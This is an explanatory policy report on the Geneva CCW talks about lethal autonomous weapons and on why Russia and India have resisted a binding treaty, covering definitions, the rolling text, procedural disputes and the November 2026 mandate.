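# Why Russia and India have resisted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons at the United Nations

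## What the Geneva talks can decide, and what a binding instrument would do

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Most of them want binding rules, but the talks have produced none. *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites a Guardian report that more than 100 states were pressing for a new law in November 2026. After Russia objected, the conference that might have opened treaty negotiations agreed only to work on an instrument that may not be legally binding. Russia has opposed binding rules throughout. India long called them premature, though by 2025 it was voting for a General Assembly resolution on the subject.

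CCW procedure allows a minority of states to hold back the majority. It is less obvious exactly what the minority is blocking, because much of the debate is about a "ban", while the rules under discussion in Geneva would leave many autonomous weapons legal.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The pilot of a remotely operated drone watches a video feed, picks the target and decides to fire. Whoever launches an autonomous weapon may decide where to launch it, but sensors and software select the particular target.

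During the war in Ukraine, a swarm of ten drones hit a field near Bakhmut around 2024 and killed at least two combatants, according to an op-ed by Asser Institute researcher León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, presented in *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026). The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets within an area that people had selected: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". That claim comes from a manufacturer, and in August 2026 Digi.no still reported, in *FN og Røde Kors advarer mot «drapsroboter»* (2026), that nobody had confirmed the battlefield use of weapons that choose and attack people with no human involvement. Fully autonomous operation against objects is less disputed; according to Digi.no, some anti-missile systems already work that way.

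The talks now use the definition in paragraph 25 of a report that the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts adopted in September 2026. It covers any combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to the United Nations transcript, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, explained a few hours before adoption that the definition depends on what a system can do. The group had considered and rejected definitions based on a system's primary function or the purpose for which its makers designed it.

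He also distinguished weapons by who chooses the specific target, which decides many practical cases. A weapon falls outside the definition if the people planning an attack send it against a particular enemy formation they have picked out. It falls inside if they have named only a class of targets and the system works out which objects in that class to hit. By Kokhanovskyy's account, the Bakhmut swarm would fall inside.

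It remains unclear which components count as part of the weapon. Earlier drafts included a component only if it was "functionally integrated", which excluded, for instance, a weather station that feeds data to a missile battery able to fire without it. The adopted wording requires only that the parts be "operating together". In den Bosch held that the two phrases mean much the same, but Aurel Sari doubted this in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). In a modern network of sensors and launchers, the devices that spot and confirm a target may change from one hour to the next, and on a literal reading each of them could become part of an autonomous weapon. States might then have to conduct legal reviews of equipment that nobody would ordinarily call a weapon.

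### A framework treaty in which every party has a veto

The CCW itself contains general provisions on scope and membership. Its restrictions are in five protocols, which are separate agreements attached to the treaty, each on one kind of weapon: fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. Any state may join the CCW, but it must accept at least two protocols when it does, and it may accept others later. A protocol binds only the states that accept it, and a new one takes effect six months after the twentieth state accepts it.

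Nobody, then, could impose a protocol on autonomous weapons on Russia or India. But the CCW parties have to adopt a protocol before any state can accept it, and they work by consensus, so they cannot adopt one while any party objects. The same rule applies to the expert group and to the decision to begin negotiations. A government that dislikes a proposed protocol can therefore decline to join and let the others go ahead, or it can block the protocol for every CCW party by objecting to its adoption.

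Bot Mutiny cites the Guardian as reporting that the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. That is consistent with the 1995 date of the protocol on blinding lasers, but it presumably excludes the 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war, which mostly concerns clearing munitions after the fighting. Consensus still has defenders. A treaty made without the main military powers would bind few of the states that build these weapons, and in den Bosch has credited the CCW with keeping governments of very different military capabilities in direct talks.

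In the UN General Assembly, by contrast, no single government can block a resolution, because each member state has one vote and a majority is enough to pass it. But the Assembly's disarmament resolutions, which begin in its First Committee, are only recommendations. The Assembly can also convene treaty negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. That treaty binds only the states that have joined it, and no nuclear-armed state has done so.

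### From informal meetings to an agreed text

The CCW parties began with informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and decided in 2016 to set up the expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group has met since 2017 and is open to all parties. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven non-binding Guiding Principles. These affirm, among other things, that international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and several campaign groups wanted the 2021 round to move on to treaty negotiations, but states agreed only to keep talking, as Al Arabiya reported in *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021).

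The 2023 mandate was a compromise. It required the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", "without prejudging its nature". The instrument could be a treaty or non-binding advice, so governments that wanted a treaty could work on the same document as those that did not. In den Bosch, who had to hold governments to the mandate, described the task as "Nothing less, but also nothing more".

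From 2024 that document was the rolling text, a working draft that the chair revised over 30 days of formal meetings and many informal ones. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 CCW parties among them, just over half of the membership. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026, but In den Bosch said in March that states would realistically miss that date (Al-Monitor, 2026).

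On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its report by consensus, including the final version of the rolling text. States agreed on the text but not on whether it should lead to a binding instrument. During the last week, France reminded other delegations that the text "is not a treaty". Before adoption, Türkiye said it would join the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations, and it restated its view that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Austria accepted the same text but asked for a mandate to turn it into a binding protocol.

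### What the rules contain

In den Bosch outlined the adopted report at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Besides the definition, the report affirms that international humanitarian law applies and includes related prohibitions and regulations. It requires control and human judgment over autonomous weapons and describes how people are to exercise both. It also lists measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life, on the basis that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect. It ends with measures on responsibility and accountability.

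The July 2026 draft gives a better idea of what this would mean in practice, though states weakened parts of it before adoption. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the draft as prohibiting the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires. For weapons the draft allowed, a state would have to test the system well before any attack, including in realistic and changing environments, and ensure that its functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets were adequately predictable and reliable.

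For most of the drafting, the standard for the human role was "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The qualifier "context-appropriate" lets the degree of supervision vary with the setting, so a ship's defence against missiles over open sea might need less than a drone over a town. The November 2024 draft prohibited the use of weapons that operate without such control, according to Digital Watch. In September 2026, Türkiye and in den Bosch both spoke of control and human judgment without the qualifier. Türkiye put on record that it does not read these words as a new legal standard, or as a demand for constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. In its view, a system may act on its own within mission limits that a human has authorised beforehand.

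A paragraph deleted from the draft shows what treaty language would add. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) provided that states "shall refrain from manufacturing", acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, apart from minimal quantities for training and for developing countermeasures. Humanitarian law mostly governs what armies do in a conflict, but this paragraph would also have covered manufacturing and exports in peacetime. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, removed a later version of it on 3 September. He explained, in the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it implies a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. He left the matter to possible future negotiations. Austria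 and Brazil regretted the loss, and Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), judged that the adopted text did not reflect all the group's progress but was still enough to start negotiations.

Supporters of a binding instrument argue that existing law leaves an accountability gap. Humanitarian law places its duties on states and individuals. Human Rights Watch (2025), reporting the concerns of Austria, Costa Rica and others, explains that if a weapon its operator could not predict kills civilians, prosecutors may be unable to hold the operator criminally liable, and suing the programmers is also hard. Russia and the United States answer that existing law is sufficient. Castellanos-Jankiewicz supports new rules but thinks the current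 proposals would not close the gap either, so a protocol may not do what its supporters hope.

### A ban, or prohibitions and restrictions

The rolling text proposed prohibiting certain systems and regulating the others, which Switzerland called a "two-tier approach". A total ban would outlaw every weapon that meets the definition in paragraph 25. Even Stop Killer Robots calls for a treaty to "prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons.

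Much would stay legal under the ICRC's proposals, even though they are far stricter than the rules the group adopted. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, which the July draft did not do. It would allow the rest to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, radars and missiles. These objects stay military, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be an ordinary civilian bus again by the afternoon, and a machine may not detect the change. An automatic system that shoots down incoming missiles could be legal under these rules.

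So a government that opposes a "ban" might still accept binding restrictions, or it might refuse any new legal duty. The talks could end in four ways, which differ mainly in legal force.

| Outcome | What states would agree on | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| No new rules | Existing humanitarian law is enough, and each state applies it | No new duties |
| Voluntary guidelines | Shared advice on matters such as testing and human control, in the manner of the Guiding Principles | None; states may follow the advice or not |
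| Politically binding declaration | A public commitment, like the one on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 | None, though a state that breaks its word may pay for it in reputation |
| Protocol to the CCW | Prohibitions and restrictions in treaty language | Legal duties for the states that accept the protocol |

One late proposal at the Review Conference of November 2026, the five-yearly meeting that sets new mandates, was for "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements", according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The parties finally adopted a mandate that refers only to "an instrument", so guidelines, a declaration and a protocol all remain possible. Any one of the 128 parties can still object when they choose among these.

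## Russia's case against new law, and how it has used the consensus rule

Russia sent the expert group a working paper (CCW/GGE.1/2017/WP.8) on 10 November 2017, just before the group first met, and has repeated most of its arguments ever since. In the paper, quoted in Defense One's *Russia to the United Nations* (2017), Russia called "the lack of working samples" of autonomous weapons the main problem in the discussion. It argued that governments were proposing to restrict weapons that nobody had built and that people understood only roughly. It added that civilian and military developers use the same technology, so limits on the weapons could also hold back civilian work. At the meeting, Russia announced that it would accept no international ban, moratorium or regulation.

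In later papers Russia argued that existing law is enough, that autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes than soldiers, and that each state should decide how its own people control them. It also insisted that the CCW was the only proper forum.

### Too early to regulate

Russia (2018) complained of "speculative discussions divorced from reality". The complaint was fair at the time, because some delegations counted weapons already in service as autonomous while others thought that real autonomous weapons did not exist yet, so they were often discussing different things. Russia wanted a definition of autonomous weapons that engineers, soldiers and lawyers could all use, and that would not go out of date or hinder civilian robotics.

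A year later, Russia offered a very narrow definition. *Potential opportunities and limitations of military uses of lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2019) proposed confining the talks to "unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that carry out missions "without any involvement of the operator". Ordnance includes munitions, so this wording would presumably exclude a drone that carries its own warhead into the target. Russia said separately that drones did not belong in the discussion at all. Its Ministry of Defence had been using a broader definition, quoted in the 2018 paper, under which an autonomous weapon system could work under an operator's remote control, autonomously, or by a combination of the two.

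Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Defense One in 2017 that Russian companies seemed to be racing to build the weapons their government said did not exist. Others at the meeting mentioned Kalashnikov, which was already marketing weapons with autonomous targeting and firing. Sam Bendett, who studies the Russian military at the Center for Naval Analyses, took a more charitable view. He thought the Russians themselves were unsure how AI-driven systems would work in battle. Scharre and Bendett could both be right, since a government can be unsure what a technology will do and still want to remain free to develop it.

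After the fighting in Ukraine, Russia can hardly maintain that there is nothing to regulate. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, mentions growing alarm over the use of lethal autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. The March Reuters report carried by Al-Monitor described them more cautiously as AI-assisted and semi-autonomous, and there is still no firm proof of fully autonomous attacks on people. Russia could therefore answer that few if any of these weapons meet its definition, but that is largely because the definition excludes munitions and anything that involves an operator.

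Russia has also changed how it talks about the weapons. In 2019 it described what "potential" autonomous weapons might do. In its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Russia called it "common knowledge" that autonomous weapons can outperform a human operator. That claim is hard to reconcile with the argument that the weapons are too hypothetical to regulate.

A more modest version of the argument is that states should agree on terms before they restrict anything. Russia (2026), writing in June about military AI in general, still considered talks on prohibitions "premature" until states shared a "basic language". They largely had one for autonomous weapons, because the parties had already agreed provisionally on how to characterise them in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). In September 2026 Russia let the paragraph 25 definition pass without objection. That definition describes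 the weapons by what they do, an approach Russia had questioned in 2018 because it would cover systems already in service.

Russia's remaining argument for calling new law "premature" is about timing. It has written more than once that attitudes to a technology may change as people gain experience with it. That may be true, but armies are gaining that experience in wars. The group's chair, In den Bosch, told Reuters that if states wait, "it almost gets to a stage where you're too late".

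### Whether existing law is enough

Russia's strongest argument is that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, so there is no gap for a treaty to fill. It is the strongest because it does not depend on whether the weapons exist. Russia's *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) argues that humanitarian law applies to all weapons "without exception" and already forbids indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks. On this view, the law's duties fall on people, so an official who gives an autonomous weapon its task must understand how it works, judge whether to use it at all, and answer for the result.

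*Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* (2024), a sympathetic account from the Russian think tank PIR Center, adds that before agreeing to any new weapons treaty, states should have clear evidence that nobody could ever use the weapon lawfully. Autonomous weapons as a class would not meet that condition, since an army can use some of them lawfully, for example to shoot down missiles.

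The test works well against a total ban but less well against the two-tier rules under discussion in Geneva. It also fits badly with the CCW's existing protocols. Russia (2024) described landmines as a "legitimate and necessary means" of security for many states, and in the same sentence praised the CCW's mines protocol as "an effective mechanism" against their improper use. So Russia accepts that special rules can be worth having for a weapon that armies may lawfully use. Its only explanation for treating autonomous weapons differently is that general law already covers them, which was also true of mines.

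Much then depends on the legal reviews required by Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use. According to the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed*, Russia treats these reviews as the necessary way to screen weapons and says it conducts them under its own national procedures. Russia wrote in its 2019 paper that it checks prototypes at every stage of development and again in service.

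Other governments cannot tell how good those checks are because, as Russia points out, Article 36 does not specify how to carry out a review or oblige a state to publish the result. Russia regards this as useful flexibility and opposes any common mandatory procedure, though it would accept a voluntary exchange of good practice. Its case relies heavily on these reviews, yet the PIR Center concedes that the vast majority of states have no procedure for them.

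### Human error, human control and civilian technology

Russia has argued since 2018 that a machine could aim more accurately than soldiers, who get tired and frightened and misidentify targets, and that it could hit fewer civilians by mistake. Its 2019 paper lists operators' errors, their mental and physical state, and their "ethical, religious or moral stance" among the human failings that lead to harm. A moral stance, however, may also stop a soldier from carrying out an unlawful order. As evidence, Russia cited examples that delegations had presented in August 2018, but it gave no error rates.

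Still, the claim is plausible for some weapons in some settings. If it is true, testing should show it, and a treaty could require the tests and allow the weapons that pass. Russia does not want such a treaty either. In a June 2026 paper, it listed "reliability, safety and robustness" among the advantages of military AI, but rejected "reliability, explainability and traceability" as subjective, non-legal categories that would only complicate the talks.

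Russia is closer to its opponents on human control than its reputation suggests. It has accepted since 2018 that people must keep control of these weapons. Its 2024 submission lists ways to do so, including limits on the types of target and on how long and over what area a weapon operates, realistic testing, trained operators, and the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off. Russia even recommends "continuous operator monitoring", which is stricter than much of what treaty supporters propose. That recommendation is hard to reconcile with defining autonomous weapons as having no operator involvement.

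Russia objects to a common standard. In 2018 it doubted that anyone could devise criteria for how "significant" human control must be. The PIR Center argues that deciding how much control is "meaningful" would be a value judgment that states could make to suit their own interests. In 2026 Russia made a similar complaint about Western principles of "responsible" military AI, which it thinks would let their sponsors act freely while restricting countries those sponsors consider "undesirable".

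A treaty could name the limits on a weapon directly instead of relying on the vague word "meaningful". According to Stop Killer Robots' *Discussions at UN on Autonomous Weapon Systems Blocked by Russia* (2022), the written proposals at the group's March 2022 session, both binding and non-binding, treated limits on time, place and type of target as important for human control. Russia's own list contains the same limits. The remaining disagreement is over who decides whether a given weapon is limited enough. If each state decides for itself, other governments have no standard by which to object.

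The worry about civilian technology has become weaker as the text has changed. Russia wrote in June 2026 that AI is neutral and that states should discuss its military application "rather than" the technologies themselves. Rules on how armies may use a weapon deal with military application. A ban on manufacture and transfer would affect industry more, but in den Bosch removed the paragraph containing that ban from the draft in September.

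### The CCW or nothing

Russia has consistently said that only the CCW strikes a proper balance between humanitarian concerns and the defence interests of states. The CCW's parties include the main countries developing autonomous weapons, and they decide by consensus. Russia also wants the expert group to have what it calls a "discussion mandate", under which the group could keep meeting but not negotiate.

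Russia defended this position most fully when it voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2024. In the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), the delegation accused the sponsors of trying "to undermine the work" of the expert group in Geneva and said their main aim was a parallel track in New York with new participants. It saw no added value in the proposed New York consultations because the Geneva group already covered the legal, technical and military questions and let non-parties attend. It also objected to "artificial deadlines" and to the resolution's emphasis on the dangers of autonomous weapons over their benefits.

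The accusation has some basis. Stop Killer Robots was calling for a separate process with different rules as early as March 2022, and a rival forum could draw governments away from Geneva. But the resolutions are not binding, and the one Russia opposed in October 2026 called on the CCW itself to "advance to negotiations", which is hard to describe as taking the subject elsewhere. Interest in other forums has also grown largely because CCW member states kept failing to agree, and Russia contributed heavily to that failure.

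### Meeting days, cameras and observers

A party that objects to an agenda, a timetable or the rules of a meeting can delay substantive discussion for days. Russia has both refused proposals and held up meetings in this way, though not always alone.

Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2020) records that in November 2018 the parties agreed to continue the expert group with two meetings in 2019. These totalled seven days, down from ten in 2018. A consensus decision does not show who wanted fewer days, so Russia's part in that dispute is harder to establish than its later conduct.

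The dispute at the Review Conference of December 2021 was over substance. Russia had told the expert group that September that it opposed a binding instrument and a moratorium, and that even talks on "rules of conduct" would be premature. The conference gave the group ten more days in 2022 but no mandate to negotiate a treaty. Stop Killer Robots blamed "the most militarized states" without naming them. The PIR Center lists China and India alongside Russia as opponents of any binding instrument. Three months after the conference, the United States led a joint paper with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom that proposed non-binding principles. Russia could have blocked a treaty mandate by itself in 2021, but it did not need to because other states also opposed one.

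According to the campaign, Russia acted alone in March 2022, when the expert group met less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia resisted the opening of the session, alleging discriminatory barriers to its participation, and then blocked basic procedural decisions for two days. The chair, Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil, then moved the meeting into an informal format so that delegates could talk, which ended the recording and live streaming. Damico supported a request to keep the stream running, but Russia blocked it. Delegates had three days left for informal discussion of autonomous weapons.

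Since then the recurring dispute has been about observers, meaning campaign groups and regional bodies such as the European Union. In September 2026 Russia argued that chapter 10 of the CCW's rules of procedure gives observers no automatic right to speak in plenary meetings, according to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026). Russia also said that observers should keep to their own field and not make accusations against states, which it said some had done in 2022 and 2023. It did not say what the accusations were, but the dates suggest they were about Ukraine.

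The dispute over the rules has taken up a good deal of the CCW's time. At the annual meeting in November 2024, delegates spent hours in closed consultations, failed to confirm the rules and continued informally, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4*. The United States was among the delegations that spoke in support of observers, so it was not siding with Russia on procedure. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* describes how the dispute resumed in November 2025.

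In August 2026 Russia conditionally allowed the expert group's last session to open. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia accepted the rules for that session only and warned that its acceptance would be "null and void" if observers made accusations against states. The group finished its report that week. So the observer issue does not have to stop a meeting, and Russia can choose when to press it.

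### The Review Conference of November 2026

The conference had to decide what would follow the expert group's report. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the committee on the subject, circulated a draft mandate on 23 October. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that the mandate provided for fifteen days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by the end of the talks. Seven countries had wanted twenty-five days and a draft in 2027.

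On the eve of the conference, Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, cited unnamed sources who expected Russia to object to observers speaking and delay substantive talks by a day or more. Russia blocked the agenda at the opening session on Monday 16 November, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Reuters reported that Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings.

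The delegates did discuss the mandate, partly behind closed doors. A clear majority backed Schialer's proposal early in the week, and about a dozen states wanted a one-year deadline. Løvold tracked the wording from then on. Square brackets in a draft mark words the parties have not agreed on.

| Stage | Proposed task | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Schialer's draft, 23 October | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 | Binding |
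| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments", all in brackets | Open |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law | Binding, with new rules only "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | A protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol"; then one with binding and non-binding "elements" | Weaker at each step |
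| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Undecided |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Undecided |

By two in the morning the majority had already given up the commitment to a treaty. Løvold writes that Russia "reportedly" still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. Losing the second phrase may matter more, because an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions has to forbid armies from doing certain things, even if it is only a political commitment. If its content is left unstated, it could be just advice on good practice.

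Sources differ in how directly they blame Russia for the weak result. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said on the record that "some countries" had objected to the word "negotiate", according to AFP's report in The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). He did not name them. Reuters attributed the result to Russia's opposition, and its account of hours spent on a handful of words comes from unnamed diplomats. The most specific claims come from Løvold, who openly favours a treaty. One, based on hallway talk, is that the head of the Russian delegation "reportedly" said Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. This is fairly likely, since Russia had asked for a "discussion mandate" for years, but nobody has confirmed it publicly.

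The United States wanted much the same result. According to Løvold, both governments had made clear before the conference that they preferred open-ended discussions to negotiations, and voluntary guidelines to a protocol. He describes American and Russian delegates cutting down the text together during the week. Reuters also lists Israel among the opponents of binding rules. In the last hours, though, the reports attribute specific objections only to Russia. It is unknown whether the United States would have accepted "negotiate" if Russia had, because after Russia refused, the United States did not have to answer.

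The mandate gives the parties 2027 and 2028 to work out the instrument by consensus, and they are to decide its legal status later. Thöni called this a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Thöni also told AFP that the next stage should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which states can regulate, which is close to the "prohibitions and restrictions" that were cut from the text during the night.

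## India's case, and its move from voting no to voting yes

India has also resisted a treaty on autonomous weapons, but unlike Russia it says it wants binding arms control in principle. Its ambassador, Anupam Ray, told the expert group on 4 March 2024 that India "favours legally binding instruments" in arms control and disarmament, but that "much more work" was needed before meaningful negotiations on a treaty for these weapons. *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray at the Group of Governmental Experts* (2024), the text of that speech, also repeats that India could support a politically binding instrument based on the Guiding Principles of 2019. Such an instrument would create no legal duties, but it would go further than the "discussion mandate" Russia wanted.

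India has some stake in those principles. An Indian diplomat, Amandeep Singh Gill, chaired the expert group in 2017 and 2018, and the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, credits India's chairmanship with leading the group towards the principles. A chair has to serve all sides, so his role is weak evidence of what India itself wanted, but it helps explain why India keeps asking the group to build on its earlier work.

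The two governments also disagree about the facts. Russia initially objected, in 2017, that there was a lack of working samples. Anupam Ray said in 2024 that armies appeared to be using weapons with autonomous characteristics "on an unprecedented scale", and he expected more of them. India concluded that any prohibitions had to take account of this "military reality", and that the CCW, which weighs military necessity against humanitarian concerns, was the best place to discuss them. Treaty supporters conclude from the same wars that time is running out. India's point is a good reason to draft the rules together with the states that have these weapons, but it does little to justify delay.

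### What India would prohibit

India made its most detailed proposal in a working paper of 16 May 2025, *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. In it, India supports prohibiting the use of fully autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law, and regulating the use of all the others. The rolling text has the same two-tier structure. The prohibition would add little by itself, because armies are already forbidden to use weapons they cannot use lawfully. The prohibition could matter more if states agreed which weapons fail that test, but the paper gives no examples.

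The paper would also keep many weapons out of the rules. India counts a weapon as fully autonomous only if humans are "out of the loop" while it identifies, selects and engages a target. It would exclude weapons already in use that have a human "in the loop" or "on the loop", which usually means that a person either approves each attack or supervises and can step in. It would also exclude uncrewed vehicles, though the reason is unclear, since a drone could identify, select and engage a target by itself. India may mean only that having nobody on board does not by itself make a vehicle an autonomous weapon, but the paper does not state this.

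India would also limit the rules to weapons designed for use against people, because it thinks the ethical problem is letting machines make life-and-death decisions. The rules would presumably not cover a weapon built to attack tanks, even though tanks have crews. The ICRC shares India's ethical concern but would completely ban autonomous weapons designed for use against people.

India's definition of an autonomous weapon has moved closer to those of other states. In March 2019 its delegation included self-learning among the characteristics of such a weapon, according to Trisha Ray's *Playing the long game on autonomous weapons*. Ray, an Indian analyst, thought this was close to the British definition, which she regarded as describing science fiction. India's 2025 paper does not mention learning and relies on identification, selection and engagement, the functions that also appear in the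 definition the expert group adopted in September 2026. The group did not adopt India's restriction of the definition to weapons designed for use against people.

Under India's proposal, each state would implement the rules "in accordance with national policies and requirements". Testing standards, automatic deactivation and training for commanders would be voluntary. This is close to Russia's view that each state should judge its own weapons. India also places "ultimate responsibility" on the human operator or user and does not want the expert group to prejudge the rules on the responsibility of states, an approach that would do little to close the accountability gap.

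### One forum, one set of rules

Anupam Ray compared competing rules to the firewalls that have split the internet and the rival blocs that have split trade and finance. He asked delegations not to use the Geneva talks to prepare "parallel sets of rules", which he thought would further weaken the multilateral system.

The Carnegie Endowment adds three likely reasons: the Geneva group has military and technical expertise, the main developers of autonomous weapons support it, and General Assembly resolutions are often not binding. The CCW also gives India a veto. India does not list the veto among its reasons, but it very likely matters to a government that wants its "differing security realities" taken into account. In explaining its position on landmines, India (2025) praised the CCW's mines protocol for considering the defence needs of states "with long borders".

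India takes part in some discussions outside the CCW. In June 2026 it co-sponsored informal exchanges in Geneva on military AI in general, where its ambassador Charanjeet Singh warned of a "real risk of fragmentation", according to NDTV. Singh wanted outside initiatives to "reinforce and enrich" the established talks. But India has not joined the declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023, and it did not endorse the call to action from that year's summit on responsible military AI. India is therefore offering to work on a politically binding text inside the CCW.

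### The technology gap

India is also concerned that new rules could favour countries that already have the technology. Its clearest written statement of this concern is in its 2025 working paper: "Access to technology for peaceful and developmental applications must not be restricted." That sentence is about civilian uses and does not mention a military gap between countries.

Most public accounts of the broader versions of the argument are paraphrases. The analyst Trisha Ray wrote in 2020 that India believed regulations "should not exacerbate existing technological gaps between countries", but the wording is Ray's. NDTV reported that Singh said on 15 June 2026 that rules on AI must not entrench technological divides. Singh also asked for "equitable access" to AI, particularly for developing countries. The subject that day was military AI as a whole, not only autonomous weapons.

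India's statement of 13 May 2014, which Trisha Ray quotes in part, raised a different worry about inequality. India wanted "increased systemic controls" on armed conflict that would not encourage governments to use force just because it promised "lesser casualties to one side". The danger here is a stronger state having the weapons, which is a reason to control them.

A treaty should narrow the gap between its parties if they all give up the same weapons. It could widen the gap if it restricted trade in software and sensors that poorer countries import, or if India joined while the leading military powers stayed out. The deleted paragraph on manufacture and transfer covered only weapons that nobody could use lawfully. India's exemption for supervised weapons already in use would help the states that have the most of them, which fits badly with its concern about inequality.

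India's nuclear history may explain some of the suspicion. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a weapon before 1967, and bars its other members from having nuclear weapons. India never joined. In October 2026 it again called for nuclear disarmament that is universal, non-discriminatory and verifiable (Times of Oman, *India calls for legally binding framework for nuclear disarmament at UN*, 2026). Trisha Ray attributes both this position and India's policy on autonomous weapons to a wariness of international regimes that limit India's ability to protect itself.

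However, Ray does not name the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and India's 2025 working paper does not mention nuclear weapons. The comparison is therefore an analyst's reading of India's motives. It is also limited, because the two-tier approach discussed in Geneva classifies weapons rather than states, so no group of countries would get a permanent right to weapons that the others had to renounce.

Many developing countries want a treaty because of the same inequality, expecting the weapons to be used against them. Pakistan was the first country to call for a ban, in 2013, and Trisha Ray identifies its main concern as the disproportionate harm to developing countries that lack the technology. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a group of fourteen, mostly Latin American but including Nigeria, the Philippines and Palestine, submitted a draft protocol to the expert group in 2023. Pakistan also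 argued for a protocol that year. Other governments have moral reasons. Chile and Zimbabwe, for example, consider it inhumane to leave decisions about life and death to a machine.

A ban on advanced autonomous weapons would take little from governments that do not expect to build them, but more from India, which does. Pakistan also has its own interest in a treaty, since it would restrain a larger and richer neighbour. India's argument about the technology gap is a fair reason to protect access to civilian technology, but a much weaker reason to refuse common limits on weapons, because so many of the states that lack the technology are asking for those limits.

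### Borders, the sea and Indian industry

India's official statements on autonomous weapons give few details about its security needs, and most of what is known comes from analysts. The Carnegie Endowment mentions surveillance along remote and mountainous borders, cross-border terrorism, and piracy in the Indian Ocean, and notes that an autonomous system can keep working where an enemy has cut communications. Trisha Ray cites Home Ministry figures showing that India's Border Security Force lost 491 people in combat between 2001 and 2016 and another 529 to suicide. Machines could do some of the work in extreme terrain.

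India has fought wars with China and Pakistan and has disputed borders with both. Human Rights Watch (2024) lists China and India among the countries investing heavily in military AI to develop autonomous weapons. India is also wary of arms control that Pakistan promotes. According to The New Indian Express' *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control* (2026), only India and Israel voted against a First Committee resolution on regional arms control moved by Pakistan and Belarus in the November 2026 vote, and India cited cross-border security.

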